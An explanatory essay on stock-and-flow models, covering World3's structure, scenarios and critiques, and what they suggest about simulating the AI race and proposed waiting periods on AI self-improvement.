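# What the World3 model teaches about modelling the AI race

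## Stock-and-flow models, World3 and the AI race

In the early 1970s, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote World3, a computer model of the world's population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used the model to warn that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its physical limits within a hundred years, most probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. World3 is a stock-and-flow model, which represents the world as accumulating quantities (stocks) and the rates at which they rise and fall (flows). Researchers now build stock-and-flow models of artificial intelligence (AI) that simulate the computing power and research effort behind AI systems, the help those systems give in building their successors, and the rivalry between the companies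 and governments that want them. Some of these researchers hope to use the results to choose policies.

### Stocks, flows and loops

World3 is built with system dynamics, a method that describes systems in terms of stocks and flows. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates and persists, such as the water in a bathtub, the people in a country or the chips in a data centre. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as births per year or chips added per year. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the method, gives company accounts as a familiar example in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (2009). The balance sheet lists stocks, the profit and loss statement lists flows, and no third page is as important. Forrester also claims that all systems consist only of stocks and flows, but the method can be used without accepting that claim.

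A flow often depends on the stock it feeds, which creates a feedback loop. In a *reinforcing loop*, growth produces more growth, as when the interest on a bank account earns interest. In a *balancing loop*, growth produces a force that opposes further growth. *The Limits to Growth* uses the older names, positive and negative feedback, where "positive" doesn't mean "good". A *delay* is a lag between a cause and its effect, such as the years it takes to build a power station or the even longer time it takes a child to become a parent.

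A small example shows how these pieces combine. A developer owns 100 units of computing power. Every year it buys new chips equal to 50% of its stock, and it retires 20% of the stock as chips wear out or become obsolete. The purchases form a reinforcing loop, because a larger stock brings in the money for larger purchases. The retirements form a balancing loop, because a larger stock loses more units each year. In the first year the developer adds 50 units and retires 20, which leaves 130. In the second it adds 65 and retires 26, which leaves 169. With S for the stock and t for the year,

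S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.5 S(t) − 0.2 S(t) = 1.3 S(t)

The stock grows by 30% a year, so it doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). The rule of thumb in *The Limits to Growth*, 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, gives 2.3 years, but it works well only for slow growth. World3's industrial sector has the same pair of loops, with factories and machines in place of chips, investment in place of purchases, and depreciation in place of retirement.

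Suppose that the developer can spend at most the price of 150 units a year, and that electricity and upkeep for each unit cost a tenth of its price a year. That leaves 150 − 0.1 S for purchases. Up to 250 units, the developer can still afford its 50%, and nothing changes. Beyond that, each extra unit raises the running costs and leaves less money for the next one, so the spending limit works as a second balancing loop. Growth slows, and the exponential curve flattens into an S shape as the stock approaches 500 units, where purchases only replace retirements (150 − 0.1 S = 0.2 S). Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, describes a shift in dominance from the reinforcing loop to the balancing one as the typical cause of such a curve.

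A delay in responding to the limit changes the result again. If the developer ignores the limit for three years and keeps buying at the old rate on credit, the stock passes 500, peaks at about 627 and then shrinks. This calculation leaves out repayment.

| Year | No spending limit | Limit acts at once | Limit acts three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
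| 4 | 286 | 286 | 286 |
| 6 | 483 | 395 | 483 |
| 7 | 627 | 426 | 627 |
| 8 | 816 | 449 | 589 |
| 12 | 2,330 | 488 | 521 |

This is overshoot. *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows's summary of the 2004 edition of their book, names three causes that are always behind it: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to that limit. The developer in the example suffers little harm, because its budget survives the excess. But goats that overgraze a hillside destroy the vegetation they live on, so the hillside can then feed fewer of them.

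The numbers 50%, 20%, 150 and 0.1 are *parameters*, which set the strength or timing of relations inside a fixed structure. The structure consists of *structural assumptions*, which are choices about which variables exist, which affect which, and what form the equations take. The example assumes that one number can stand for all kinds of chips, that purchases depend on the stock already in place, and that the budget is fixed. Doubling the budget to 300 raises the plateau from 500 units to 1,000 but doesn't remove it. If the budget instead rises fast enough with the stock, because more computing power earns more revenue, there is no plateau. Parameters can also change the kind of curve (with purchases at 15%, the stock would shrink from the start), but someone who varies only the parameters will never discover that the model omits the effect of revenue on the budget.

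### Where World3 came from

Forrester came to the study of society from engineering. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he worked on automatic control and invented magnetic core memory for computers before moving to MIT's school of management in 1956. There he applied the engineering idea of feedback to companies, and explained waves of hiring and layoffs as the result of managers responding too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He then wrote a book on cities.

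World3 was built for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials that grew out of a meeting called by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei in Rome in April 1968. The Club's members believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and economic disruption were so entangled that institutions dealing with them one at a time would fail. Forrester attended one of the Club's meetings in 1970, sketched a world model on the flight home and had a working version, World2, a few weeks later. The Club offered to sponsor the work, but Forrester preferred to continue independently. Dennis Meadows, his colleague and former student, instead assembled an MIT team for the Club's project, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. That team's model, World3, has about 150 equations, of which only 12 describe stocks.

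Meadows and colleagues wanted to know whether the world system would level off smoothly, oscillate around its limits or collapse as it neared them. They called the model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished" and published their findings before the full technical report. They argued that decisions with effects lasting decades "cannot wait for perfect models and total understanding", and that people will make those decisions with some model anyway, even if it is only in their heads. A written model opens its assumptions to criticism, and a computer can work out their consequences without slips, including the consequences of any assumptions that are wrong.

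Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, three of the 1972 book's four authors, revised it twice. *Beyond the Limits* (1992) argued that humanity had already exceeded what the planet could sustain in many areas, and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) presented ten new scenarios. Accounts differ slightly on how much the model changed. American Scientist found "only subtle changes", while the researcher Gaya Herrington, in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), described the scenarios as varying slightly to moderately from book to book. Anyone comparing World3 with later data therefore needs to state which version they are using.

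### What an AI race is, and why people simulate it

An *AI race* is a competition in which developers or states gain from reaching advanced AI first and may give up safety for speed. A competitor who thinks the pace is dangerous may still see reasons not to stop. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, is one example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives drive a "race to the bottom" between companies, and called for slower progress. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a halt, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

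Feedback loops are easy to find in the AI race. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. This is a reinforcing loop, and rivalry can form another if one developer's advance leads the others to spend more. Money, chips and regulation may create balancing loops, and the work of understanding and controlling new systems lags behind their development. The race therefore has both growth and delay, but what would act as the limit is much less obvious than in a model of a finite planet.

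Nobody can run the AI race twice, once with a given rule and once without it. Forrester made this kind of argument for simulation in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, a 1971 essay reprinted in Reason magazine. He observed that people would never send a spaceship to the moon without first testing prototypes and simulating its path, yet societies adopt laws with no such trial.

Forrester (1971) argued that intuition is a poor substitute for a model because the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave. People learn about feedback from simple cases like filling a glass of water, and a system with five stocks is already too complex for them to understand intuitively. In the lecture *All Models Are Wrong*, Sterman (2002), Forrester's successor as head of MIT's system dynamics group, cited research showing that people understand feedback, accumulation and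 delays poorly, though they can learn to do better.

Forrester's favourite illustration came from his model of a city, to which he added a job-training programme that cost nothing and moved people straight from the unskilled pool into skilled work. Unemployment in the model rose because businesses stopped training people, the surplus of skilled workers pushed some of them back into the unskilled pool, and the programme's reputation drew unemployed people from other cities. When Forrester showed the result to a group from Boston business and politics, one of them remarked that Detroit had the country's best job training and its fastest-rising unemployment. A remark about one city is weak evidence that the model was right, but the episode is better evidence that a simulation can reveal consequences of its author's assumptions that the author had not noticed.

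Proposals to limit the pace of AI are now under debate. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics wanted to go further. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

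Lifland's response also shows how a simulation can inform such a dispute. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, delays it by about two weeks. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks, another step that Anthropic has taken, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research carries on. Few people would have guessed that the six-week postponement causes a much shorter delay than the two-week wait. Lifland adds that the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain and that the figure for the postponed training run is probably a little low.

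### Three uses of a model

People use models like this for at least three purposes, and a model may be good for one and useless for another.

*Forecasting a date* means saying when something will happen, such as the year AI systems take over AI research. It needs good parameters and starting values because small errors compound. If the developer in the example buys 45% a year instead of 50%, its stock grows by 25% a year and doubles in 3.1 years instead of 2.6. Over ten doublings, the forecast is off by almost five years.

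*Explaining a pattern of behaviour* means showing why a quantity levels off, oscillates or collapses, without predicting when. Meadows and colleagues said this was their aim, and compared it to describing the path of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can say that the ball will slow down, stop and fall back, but saying how high it will go and when it will land takes exact information about the throw, the ball and the wind. They wrote that World3's graphs "are not exact predictions", and that a population figure for 1993 accurate to a few percent would require a far more complicated model. An explanation of this kind can still hold if the model's parameters are wrong, but not if the model leaves out an important feedback loop.

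*Comparing policies* means running the model with and without a measure and looking at the difference, in the hope that an error common to both runs will largely cancel out. Suppose a government wants to restrain the developer in the example and considers two rules. The first halves the budget, which lowers the plateau from 500 units to 250. The second halves the rate of purchase, to 25% of the stock. Growth then drops to 5% a year, but the stock still reaches 500, only much later. This holds for any purchase rate above 20%, because the plateau depends only on the budget, the retirement rate and the running cost (150 / 0.3). A government could therefore rely on the result without knowing the exact purchase rate. But the comparison assumes a fixed budget. If revenue grows with computing power, there may be no plateau for either rule to lower or postpone, and more accurate parameters will not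 reveal the mistake.

Lifland's figures for waiting periods are a comparison of this third sort, though they come from a model that also produces dates. Critics and admirers have had five decades to test World3 as a forecast, as an explanation and as a guide to policy, but hardly any time to test models of an AI race. World3's record is therefore some of the best evidence available on which of these uses, if any, a stock-and-flow model of AI development can support.

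## How World3 produces growth, overshoot and collapse

World3 divides the world into five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. The steep falls in its graphs come from the links between these sectors, and above all from a short calculation about industrial capital that a reader can redo by hand, not from any equation that describes a collapse. The MIT team published the equations in a technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974). Two software versions of the model are also useful references: WorldDynamics lists the equations with their page numbers, and Wolfram's *Scenario_1* gives the constants of the 2004 edition.

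### The five sectors

The population sector has four of the model's 12 stocks, one for each age group (0–14, 15–44, 45–64, and 65 and over). Capital has two, industrial capital (factories and machines) and service capital (such as schools and hospitals). Agriculture has four: farmland, land that could become farmland, land under cities and industry, and soil fertility. Resources and pollution have one each, so a single number represents oil, iron and every other nonrenewable material, and another represents all long-lived pollutants, including lead, mercury and pesticides.

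Births depend on the number of people aged 15 to 44 and on how many children they have. Deaths depend on life expectancy, which World3 calculates by multiplying a base value of 28 years by factors for food, health services, crowding and pollution. Food at three times the subsistence level has a factor of 1.3, and the best health services have a factor of 2. Without crowding or pollution, life expectancy is then 28 × 1.3 × 2 = 73 years. If food falls to half the subsistence level, its factor drops to 0.5 and life expectancy to 28 years, even if health services stay the same.

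Farmers can raise yields with fertilizer, machinery and irrigation, but with diminishing returns. The first $40 of inputs per hectare triples the yield, and the next $40 raises it by only about a quarter. New land costs $300 a hectare when 70% of the world's potential farmland is unused, and $7,400 when 10% is. Intensive farming also erodes the soil, and cities spread over the fields.

Both industry and farming emit pollution. At the 1970 level, nature breaks down half of it in a year and a half, but this slows as pollution accumulates, and at about 250 times the 1970 level the half-life is 11 times as long. Pollution harms crops well before it harms people directly. At ten times the 1970 level, soil loses fertility at a rate of 10% a year, before any recovery, while life expectancy drops by 1%. Meadows and colleagues had hardly any global data on pollution and life expectancy. They tried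 several curves relating the two, found that the choice did not substantially change the model's general behaviour, and settled on a conservative guess.

### Births and reinvestment

Growth in World3 comes from two reinforcing loops, births and the reinvestment of industrial output, which are opposed by two balancing loops, deaths and depreciation. Growth can speed up when a balancing loop weakens. The world's population growth rate rose from about 0.3% a year in 1650 to 2.1% in 1970, even though fertility fell slightly, because medicine, public health and better food supplies cut the death rate by more.

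The loops also affect each other. Industry supplies farms and hospitals, which lengthens lives, but it also reduces births. In the technical report's table, families in a world with industrial output of $800 per person want 40% fewer children than families in a world with no industrial output. The effect is delayed by about 20 years. Some time after industry starts to decline, families want more children again.

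### When capital starts to shrink

Write K for industrial capital and O for industrial output per year. World3 calculates output as

O = K × (1 − e) × u / v

Here e is the share of capital that goes into extracting resources, and v is the capital-output ratio, the amount of capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. The share of capital in use is u, which drops below 1 only when workers are too scarce to run all the machines. Capital then changes at the rate

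dK/dt = r × O − K / L

where L is the average lifetime of capital and r is the share of output that becomes new industrial capital. Industry gets what the other uses leave over, so r equals 1 minus the shares for consumption, farming and services. Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth rate = r × (1 − e) × u / v − 1 / L

Wolfram lists a capital-output ratio of 3 years and a capital lifetime of 14 years. Climatematch Academy, a course that runs World3 in Python, also uses a lifetime of 14 years. With these values and all capital in use, capital grows only while r × (1 − e) exceeds 3/14, or about 0.21.

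Consumption takes 43% of output. When food and services match what people expect for their income, farming and services take 10% each, which leaves 37% for industry. The technical report's table sets the extraction share e according to how much of the original resources remains. The last two columns below follow from e if r stays at 0.37.

| Resources remaining | Capital used for extraction (e) | r × (1 − e) | Growth of capital per year |
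|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 100% | 5% | 0.35 | +4.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.33 | +4.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.30 | +2.7% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.19 | −1.0% |
| 20% | 70% | 0.11 | −3.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.04 | −5.9% |

Depletion has no effect until 40% of the resources have gone, and little effect for some time after that. Then the share of capital used for extraction rises from 20% to 50% as the remaining resources fall from 40% to 30%. Capital starts to shrink when extraction takes 42% of it, with about a third of the resources still in the ground. Even if farming and services received nothing and r rose to 0.57, the decline would begin with just under a quarter left. World3's economy can therefore collapse before its resources run out, because extracting the rest takes too much capital.

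### The standard run

The standard run begins in 1900 with 1.6 billion people and reaches 3.5 billion in 1970. Its curves broadly match the historical record up to then. In 1970, about 95% of the resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

But the rate of use rises with population and income. In World3, when industrial output per person doubles from $200 to $400, each person uses three times as many resources, so resource use in a poor world grows faster than industry. If resource use grew by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the initial rate would run out in about 60 years (ln(1 + 250 × 0.04) / 0.04).

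As the remaining ore gets poorer, a rising share of capital goes into extraction, and the rest of the economy produces less. Eventually investment falls below depreciation and the capital stock shrinks. If investment stopped, half of the industrial capital would wear out within ten years. Less capital produces less output to reinvest, so the loop that drove the growth now speeds up the decline. Farms lose fertilizer and machinery, and hospitals lose equipment. Food shortages then divert more output to farming, which leaves even less for industry. Population keeps rising until the lack of food and health services raises the death rate so much that population falls.

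Meadows and colleagues considered each World3 run valid only up to the point where growth ends, because the model's social assumptions came from a period of growth and people would behave differently in a decline. So the falling part of the curves has the weakest support, by their own account. They were more confident that growth would end within a century, because they had chosen optimistic values where they were unsure and had left out wars and epidemics.

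### Why growth overshoots

Meadows and colleagues attribute the overshoot to delays, and World3 has several long ones. Pollution takes 20 years to take full effect. People take about as long to notice a change in life expectancy and to adjust family size to a new income. A population with many young people can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement level.

The damage caused by a delay depends on the speed of growth. Over a 20-year delay, a population grows by 6% at the 1650 rate of 0.3% a year, and by about half at the 1970 rate of 2.1%. Industrial output would almost quadruple at its mid-1960s rate of 7% a year. Meadows and colleagues compare growth with such a delay to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

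Overshoot alone doesn't cause a collapse. The AI developer in the earlier example overshot, then shrank back towards its plateau. In World3, growing past the limit also lowers it. Intensive farming erodes the land that feeds the population, heavy pollution slows its own breakdown, and used-up resources don't come back. When population and industry fall, there may be no plateau at the old level to return to.

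In the standard run, however, delays matter less for industry than this explanation suggests. World3's extraction share responds to depletion without delay. Resources have no inflow, so an industry that keeps consuming them at a high rate must eventually shrink, however promptly anyone responds. The delays better explain why population keeps growing after industry starts to shrink, and why pollution can rise so far beyond a harmful level.

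### Four scenarios

The master's thesis *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compares four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. Branderhorst later published as Gaya Herrington.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run (BAU) | Historical relations continue | Resource depletion causes a collapse |
| BAU2 | Twice the initial resources | Pollution causes a collapse |
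| Comprehensive technology (CT) | BAU2, plus exceptionally fast development and adoption of technology | Rising technology costs cause a decline, without a collapse |
| Stabilized world (SW) | CT, plus a change in social values and priorities | Population levels off, and welfare stays high |

BAU2 is usually described as doubling the initial resources, but according to Wolfram, the 2004 version also reduces the capital needed for extraction from 2002 onward. When 10% of the resources remain, extraction takes 10% of capital instead of 90%. With r at 0.37, capital would start to shrink only when about 6% of the resources were left, compared with a third in the standard run. The world can therefore use nearly three times as much as in the standard run before depletion alone ends industrial growth. The 1972 book doubled the resources without changing the capital needed for extraction, and pollution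 ended growth there too.

The comprehensive technology scenario adds pollution control, higher farm yields, protection against erosion and more efficient use of resources. The 2004 edition assumes faster technical progress than the first book did, which is one reason to treat the two versions separately. In the corresponding 1972 run, technology delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

The stabilized world also weakens the two reinforcing loops. Families have two children and perfect birth control, and society limits industrial output in favour of health and education. In the 1972 book, Meadows and colleagues reached this kind of result through a series of experiments. When they first held population constant by setting births equal to deaths, industrial output per person grew even faster until resources ran short. Holding capital constant while population grew also failed. Stopping population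 growth in 1975 and capital growth in 1985 avoided the severe overshoot, but resource shortages eventually reduced output.

A lasting balance needed technical changes as well. Meadows and colleagues cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, shifted spending towards services and food, and protected the soil. They also made capital last longer, so that maintaining it took less investment. For example, extending its lifetime from 14 to 20 years would lower the break-even value of r × (1 − e) from 0.21 to 0.15. In the resulting run, average income settled at about $1,800 a year, half the American average at the time and three times the world average.

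*The Limits to Growth* then relaxed its least realistic assumption, that population and capital could stop growing immediately, and compared starting the policies in 1975 with starting them in 2000. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used about as many resources as it used from 1975 to 2100 with the earlier start.

### One limit after another

Meadows and colleagues concluded more generally from their technology runs that, if growth continues, removing one limit only lets the system grow until it reaches another. They added the following measures to the standard run.

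| Measures | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling | Pollution |
| The same, plus pollution control | Food shortage |
| The same, plus doubled farm yields | Pollution |
| Resource measures, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these measures | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

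The capital equation shows how a food shortage can bring down industry even when resources are plentiful. As food runs short, farming takes a larger share of industrial output. If that share rises from 10% to about 24% and nothing else changes, the share left for industry falls to about 23%. When 5% of capital is used to extract resources, that is just enough to replace the industrial capital that wears out. Any further shift towards farming makes industrial capital shrink.

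Pollution rises again after yields double because more food and output allow industry to keep growing. Pollution control cuts emissions per unit of output to a quarter, but total emissions return to their original level once output has quadrupled, which takes 31 years at 4.6% growth a year. Extra resources also delay depletion only briefly. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use runs out in about 60 years, and doubling it extends that to 76.

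This arithmetic supports the claim only for one-time improvements. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed improvement, but it might not overtake one that continues year after year. The 1972 runs mostly test one-time improvements. Wolfram's constants for the 2004 version include technologies that can keep improving, with a 20-year development delay. In that version, comprehensive technology no longer ends in collapse, but it still ends in decline because the technology becomes too expensive. The newer version therefore supports the claim that solving one problem can expose another, but it undermines the stronger 1972 conclusion that technology without deliberate limits on growth always leads to collapse.

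## What World3 left out: technology, prices and regions

World3 can produce only the responses that its equations contain. As resources dwindle in the standard run, extraction takes increasing amounts of capital, but no price rises, nobody invents a substitute and no government steps in. Critics in the 1970s objected to these omissions at least as strongly as to the model's numbers. Because they were objecting to the model's structure, changing its parameters can't settle the dispute.

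Two critiques from 1973 shaped the dispute. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's World2. *Models of Doom*, by a group at the University of Sussex, also dealt with World3. Hecox (1976), in a survey of the debate titled *Limits to Growth Revisited*, called *Models of Doom* the first reasoned critique by people who had seen the technical model.

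### Equations read on their own

Nordhaus's title refers to his charge that Forrester made up his equations. World2 connects 43 variables through 22 non-linear relationships and a few linear ones, and Nordhaus wrote that none of these relationships came from data or empirical studies. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, disputes this in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He says that Forrester and the MIT team chose their constants with historical data in mind but left the data out of their graphs. Nordhaus softened the charge in his second critique, *Lethal Model 2* (1992), where he accepted that the MIT team seemed to have fitted some equations to data, including the one for population.

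In an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus listed three faults, the first of which was Forrester's assumption that population grows faster as people get richer. Nordhaus said almost every empirical study had found the opposite. Correcting that one assumption in a simplified version of World2 gave "absolutely different" results, with greater affluence than the world had ever seen.

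Forrester and his colleagues Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had judged an equation without its feedbacks. According to Resilience, he had isolated the effect of material living standards on births by holding food, crowding and pollution constant, then compared the resulting curve with data from countries where all of these had changed. When Forrester's team ran the complete model, its birth rates varied with income roughly as they do in the historical data.

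This is a good reply on population, because other loops can outweigh a single relation or even reverse its apparent effect. It works less well for another of Nordhaus's objections, that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields in World2 would quadruple pig iron output. Bardi answers that the other equations would correct this, but he doesn't show a run in which they do. Feedbacks may well stop furnaces and ore fields from doubling together, but the relation between them and output would still be wrong, and a policy that raised both would expose the error.

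The population dispute matters less for World3 than Nordhaus thought when he expected his correction to transform the MIT team's results too. Families in World3 already want fewer children as industry grows, and resources still ran short when Meadows and colleagues held population constant.

### Technology that keeps improving

The second fault Nordhaus found was the lack of technical progress. According to the studies he cited to Oltmans, output from a given quantity of labour, capital, land and resources had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. In Forrester's model and the MIT team's, he said, the same inputs always yield the same output, with no allowance for inventions such as computers or more efficient engines. He admitted that nobody could say for sure how fast technology had to improve to keep the system viable.

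Eighteen years later, Nordhaus calculated an answer with a model small enough to solve by hand. Output Y depends on the level of technology H, labour N, resources R, land T and capital K:

Y = H × N^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Land is constant, and capital grows in step with output, as it roughly does in World3. People use a fixed share μ of the remaining resources each year, so resource use shrinks at the rate μ. If labour grows at the rate n and technology at the rate h, output grows by h + 0.6n − 0.1μ, plus 0.2 times its own growth rate. Solving for that growth rate and subtracting n gives the growth of output per person:

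g = 1.25h − 0.25n − 0.125μ

Without technical progress, only the two negative terms remain, so living standards fall as more people share the same land and resources dwindle. Nordhaus set population growth at 1% a year and the decline in resource use at 0.5%. Technology then has to improve by 0.25% a year to stop the fall, and he put the historical rate of improvement in developed countries at 1% to 2%.

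| Technical progress per year (h) | Growth of output per person per year | Output per person after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | About 27% lower |
| 0.25% | 0% | Unchanged |
| 1% | +0.94% | About 2.5 times as high |
| 2% | +2.19% | Almost 9 times as high |

The reversal also depends on an assumption about substitution. Nordhaus's equation lets labour and capital replace resources without limit, so halving the supply of resources lowers output by only 7% (0.5^0.1 = 0.93). If resources are instead what he calls *essential*, meaning that every unit of output needs some minimum amount of them, output eventually grows no faster than h − μ. With technical progress of 1% a year, that limit is 0.5%, which is slower than population growth, so output per person falls by about 0.5% a year instead of rising by 0.94%. Modellers therefore have to test the two assumptions separately.

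By World3's own numbers, the two sides are close on how fast resource use per unit of output must fall. The resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, and the economy can use about 160 years' worth before capital starts to shrink. If total use falls by 0.6% a year, it never adds up to more than about 160 years' worth (1 / 0.006). With output growing by 1.9% a year, resource use per unit of output would then have to fall by about 2.5% a year. In Nordhaus's case with 1% technical progress, output grows at the same rate and resource use per unit of output falls by 2.4% a year.

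Nordhaus and the World3 team disagree about whether this saving will happen. Nordhaus's equation produces it cheaply by substituting labour and capital for resources, while World3 ties each person's resource use to income through a fixed curve. Nordhaus worked out the changes in *Beyond the Limits* from a computer program the team had supplied. He found that they had lowered this curve to match an observed fall in resource use per unit of output. But the new curve was also fixed, so they had treated a trend as a one-time correction.

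Meadows and colleagues could reply that they had tested technology in 1972, and that even their most optimistic runs with it ended in collapse. But Nordhaus objected that doubling the resources or the farm yields leaves the causes of decline in place. He found the collapse unsurprising given the assumptions the modellers had put in.

The comprehensive technology scenario of 2004 is a better reply because technology keeps improving in it, yet the cost of that technology still causes a decline. Nordhaus's equation omits this cost and assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. Nordhaus didn't claim to have proved that growth would continue. He called the argument "ultimately an empirical matter" and wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had said the pessimistic scenario could not happen.

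### Prices and substitutes

The third fault Nordhaus described to Oltmans was the absence of any adaptation, especially through prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price usually rises, so buyers economise, recycle or switch materials, and companies look for new deposits. World3 contains only part of this balancing loop. Scarcity makes extraction more expensive, but this reduces resource use only by making people poorer, since people at a given income don't use less. Nordhaus compared the people in Forrester's model to lemmings that keep going over the cliff.

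Nordhaus tested whether resources had become scarcer by comparing their prices with wages in the United States. Relative to wages, the prices of oil and coal fell to between a fifth and about a sixth of their earlier level from 1880 to 1970. Copper, iron ore, lead and zinc became cheaper by 1.6% to 2.4% a year over about a century. Even farmland, whose supply is nearly fixed, became cheaper relative to labour. Most of these relative prices levelled off or rose after about 1970, though many fell again in the 1980s.

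Falling resource prices are weaker evidence of lasting abundance than they seem. In comments published with Nordhaus's paper, the economist Robert Stavins cited theoretical work by Robert Pindyck implying that a resource's price can fall for a long time, then rise as exploration and better extraction methods yield less and less. Margaret Slade had found this U-shaped path for many resources. Prices also reflect only what buyers and sellers know, so if they overestimate the remaining deposits, prices won't reflect how scarce the resource is.

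Nordhaus conceded that even a perfect price system could not prevent decline if an essential resource with no substitute ran out, because prices "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". But after adding up studies of energy, minerals, land, local pollution and global warming, he estimated that limited resources and environmental damage would slow world growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year from 1980 to 2050. Output in 2050 would be about 19% lower than if resources stayed as easy to obtain as they were, a substantial loss but far smaller than the collapse in World3.

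The objection about prices is much weaker for goods that nobody owns. A factory pays nothing for polluting the air unless a government charges it, and Nordhaus told Oltmans that the price system could not be expected to provide clean air and water. Stavins argued that overshoot and collapse make more sense for some living species than for minerals. Hunters could wipe out the passenger pigeon without shooting every bird, because a population can shrink by itself once it falls below some minimum number. The objection is therefore stronger against the standard run, where resource depletion ends growth, than against BAU2, where pollution does.

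Governments and voters can respond where markets don't, and the Sussex group emphasised such responses. In a postscript to *Models of Doom* that Hecox quotes, Marie Jahoda argued that sudden breaks in history had come from human action, never from the physical world, and that people change their institutions when conditions become intolerable. Hecox agreed that World3 contains no such adaptation. But he noted that the critics had not explained why they ignored the delay in recognising a problem, which might be harmless for a local copper shortage but not for a pollutant that takes 20 years to show its effects. To model societies credibly, a replacement for World3 would have to include both the response and its delay.

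### One world and one pollutant

World3 also has a single population, one stock of pollution and no borders, so its averages can hide a disaster. Suppose that half the world's people have three times the food they need for subsistence and the rest have half of what they need. In World3's calculation of life expectancy, the factors for these two diets are 1.3 and 0.5. For the second group, the base value of 28 years falls to 14 before health services add anything. But the average diet is 1.75 times subsistence, so a model with a single world population calculates a food factor above 1 and doesn't show the famine. A global curve can allow for a typical degree of inequality, but not for a change in it.

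Averaging can bias the result in the opposite direction for pollution. Smoke and sewage collect in particular places, where people notice them and demand action long before the global average becomes dangerous. According to Hecox, the pollution chapter of *Models of Doom* argued that adding all pollutants together draws attention away from "urgent, and still soluble problems" towards an imaginary race against global asphyxiation. The chapter concluded that this part of World3 did not improve understanding of pollution or of how it interacts with the rest of the world. Other critics questioned the assumption that technology could cut pollution to a quarter of its 1970 level but no further.

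Models with more regions produced different futures. Hughes (1985), in *World Models*, compared several that followed *The Limits to Growth*. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel's model divided the world into 12 regions and showed mass starvation in South Asia in most scenarios, but no single global collapse. In a model from the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, hunger and poverty came mainly from unequal distribution, and outcomes improved greatly if societies became more equal. World3 could not have produced either finding. Because it has only one region, it also leaves out the benefits of trade and the dependence trade can create.

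The defence of aggregation is that a question about the limits of the whole planet may not need regional detail. A detailed model needs far more data, and its extra equations can make its behaviour harder to understand. Nordhaus, who preferred models of one or two equations, agreed with the second point and told Oltmans that the builder of a model like Forrester's didn't "have a prayer of understanding" it. Critics were therefore asking for both more detail and less complexity. The review *Global modelling* (1999) lists high aggregation, scarce data and subjective assumptions as the reasons such models never entered the scientific mainstream, and describes them as more useful for qualitative results than for numbers.

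### Adding data centres to World3

In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) of the University of Toronto asked whether the 2004 version can represent the environmental effects of computing, especially the construction and operation of data centres for AI. They first planned a separate AI sector starting in 2020, but it needed too much data and too many new equations, so they settled for a third source of pollution alongside industry and farming.

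In this version, a share of industrial output goes to AI. The model multiplies this spending by one coefficient for carbon emissions and another for electronic waste, then converts the result into World3's units of pollution. Both coefficients fall as hardware becomes more efficient and recycling improves, but never below a minimum. The model adds the resulting pollution to World3's existing pollution stock.

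Compared with the standard run, pollution peaks later and 4% higher. The gap then widens as pollution falls more slowly.

| Year | Additional pollution compared with the standard run |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% |
| 2040 | 3.8% |
| 2060 | 21.7% |
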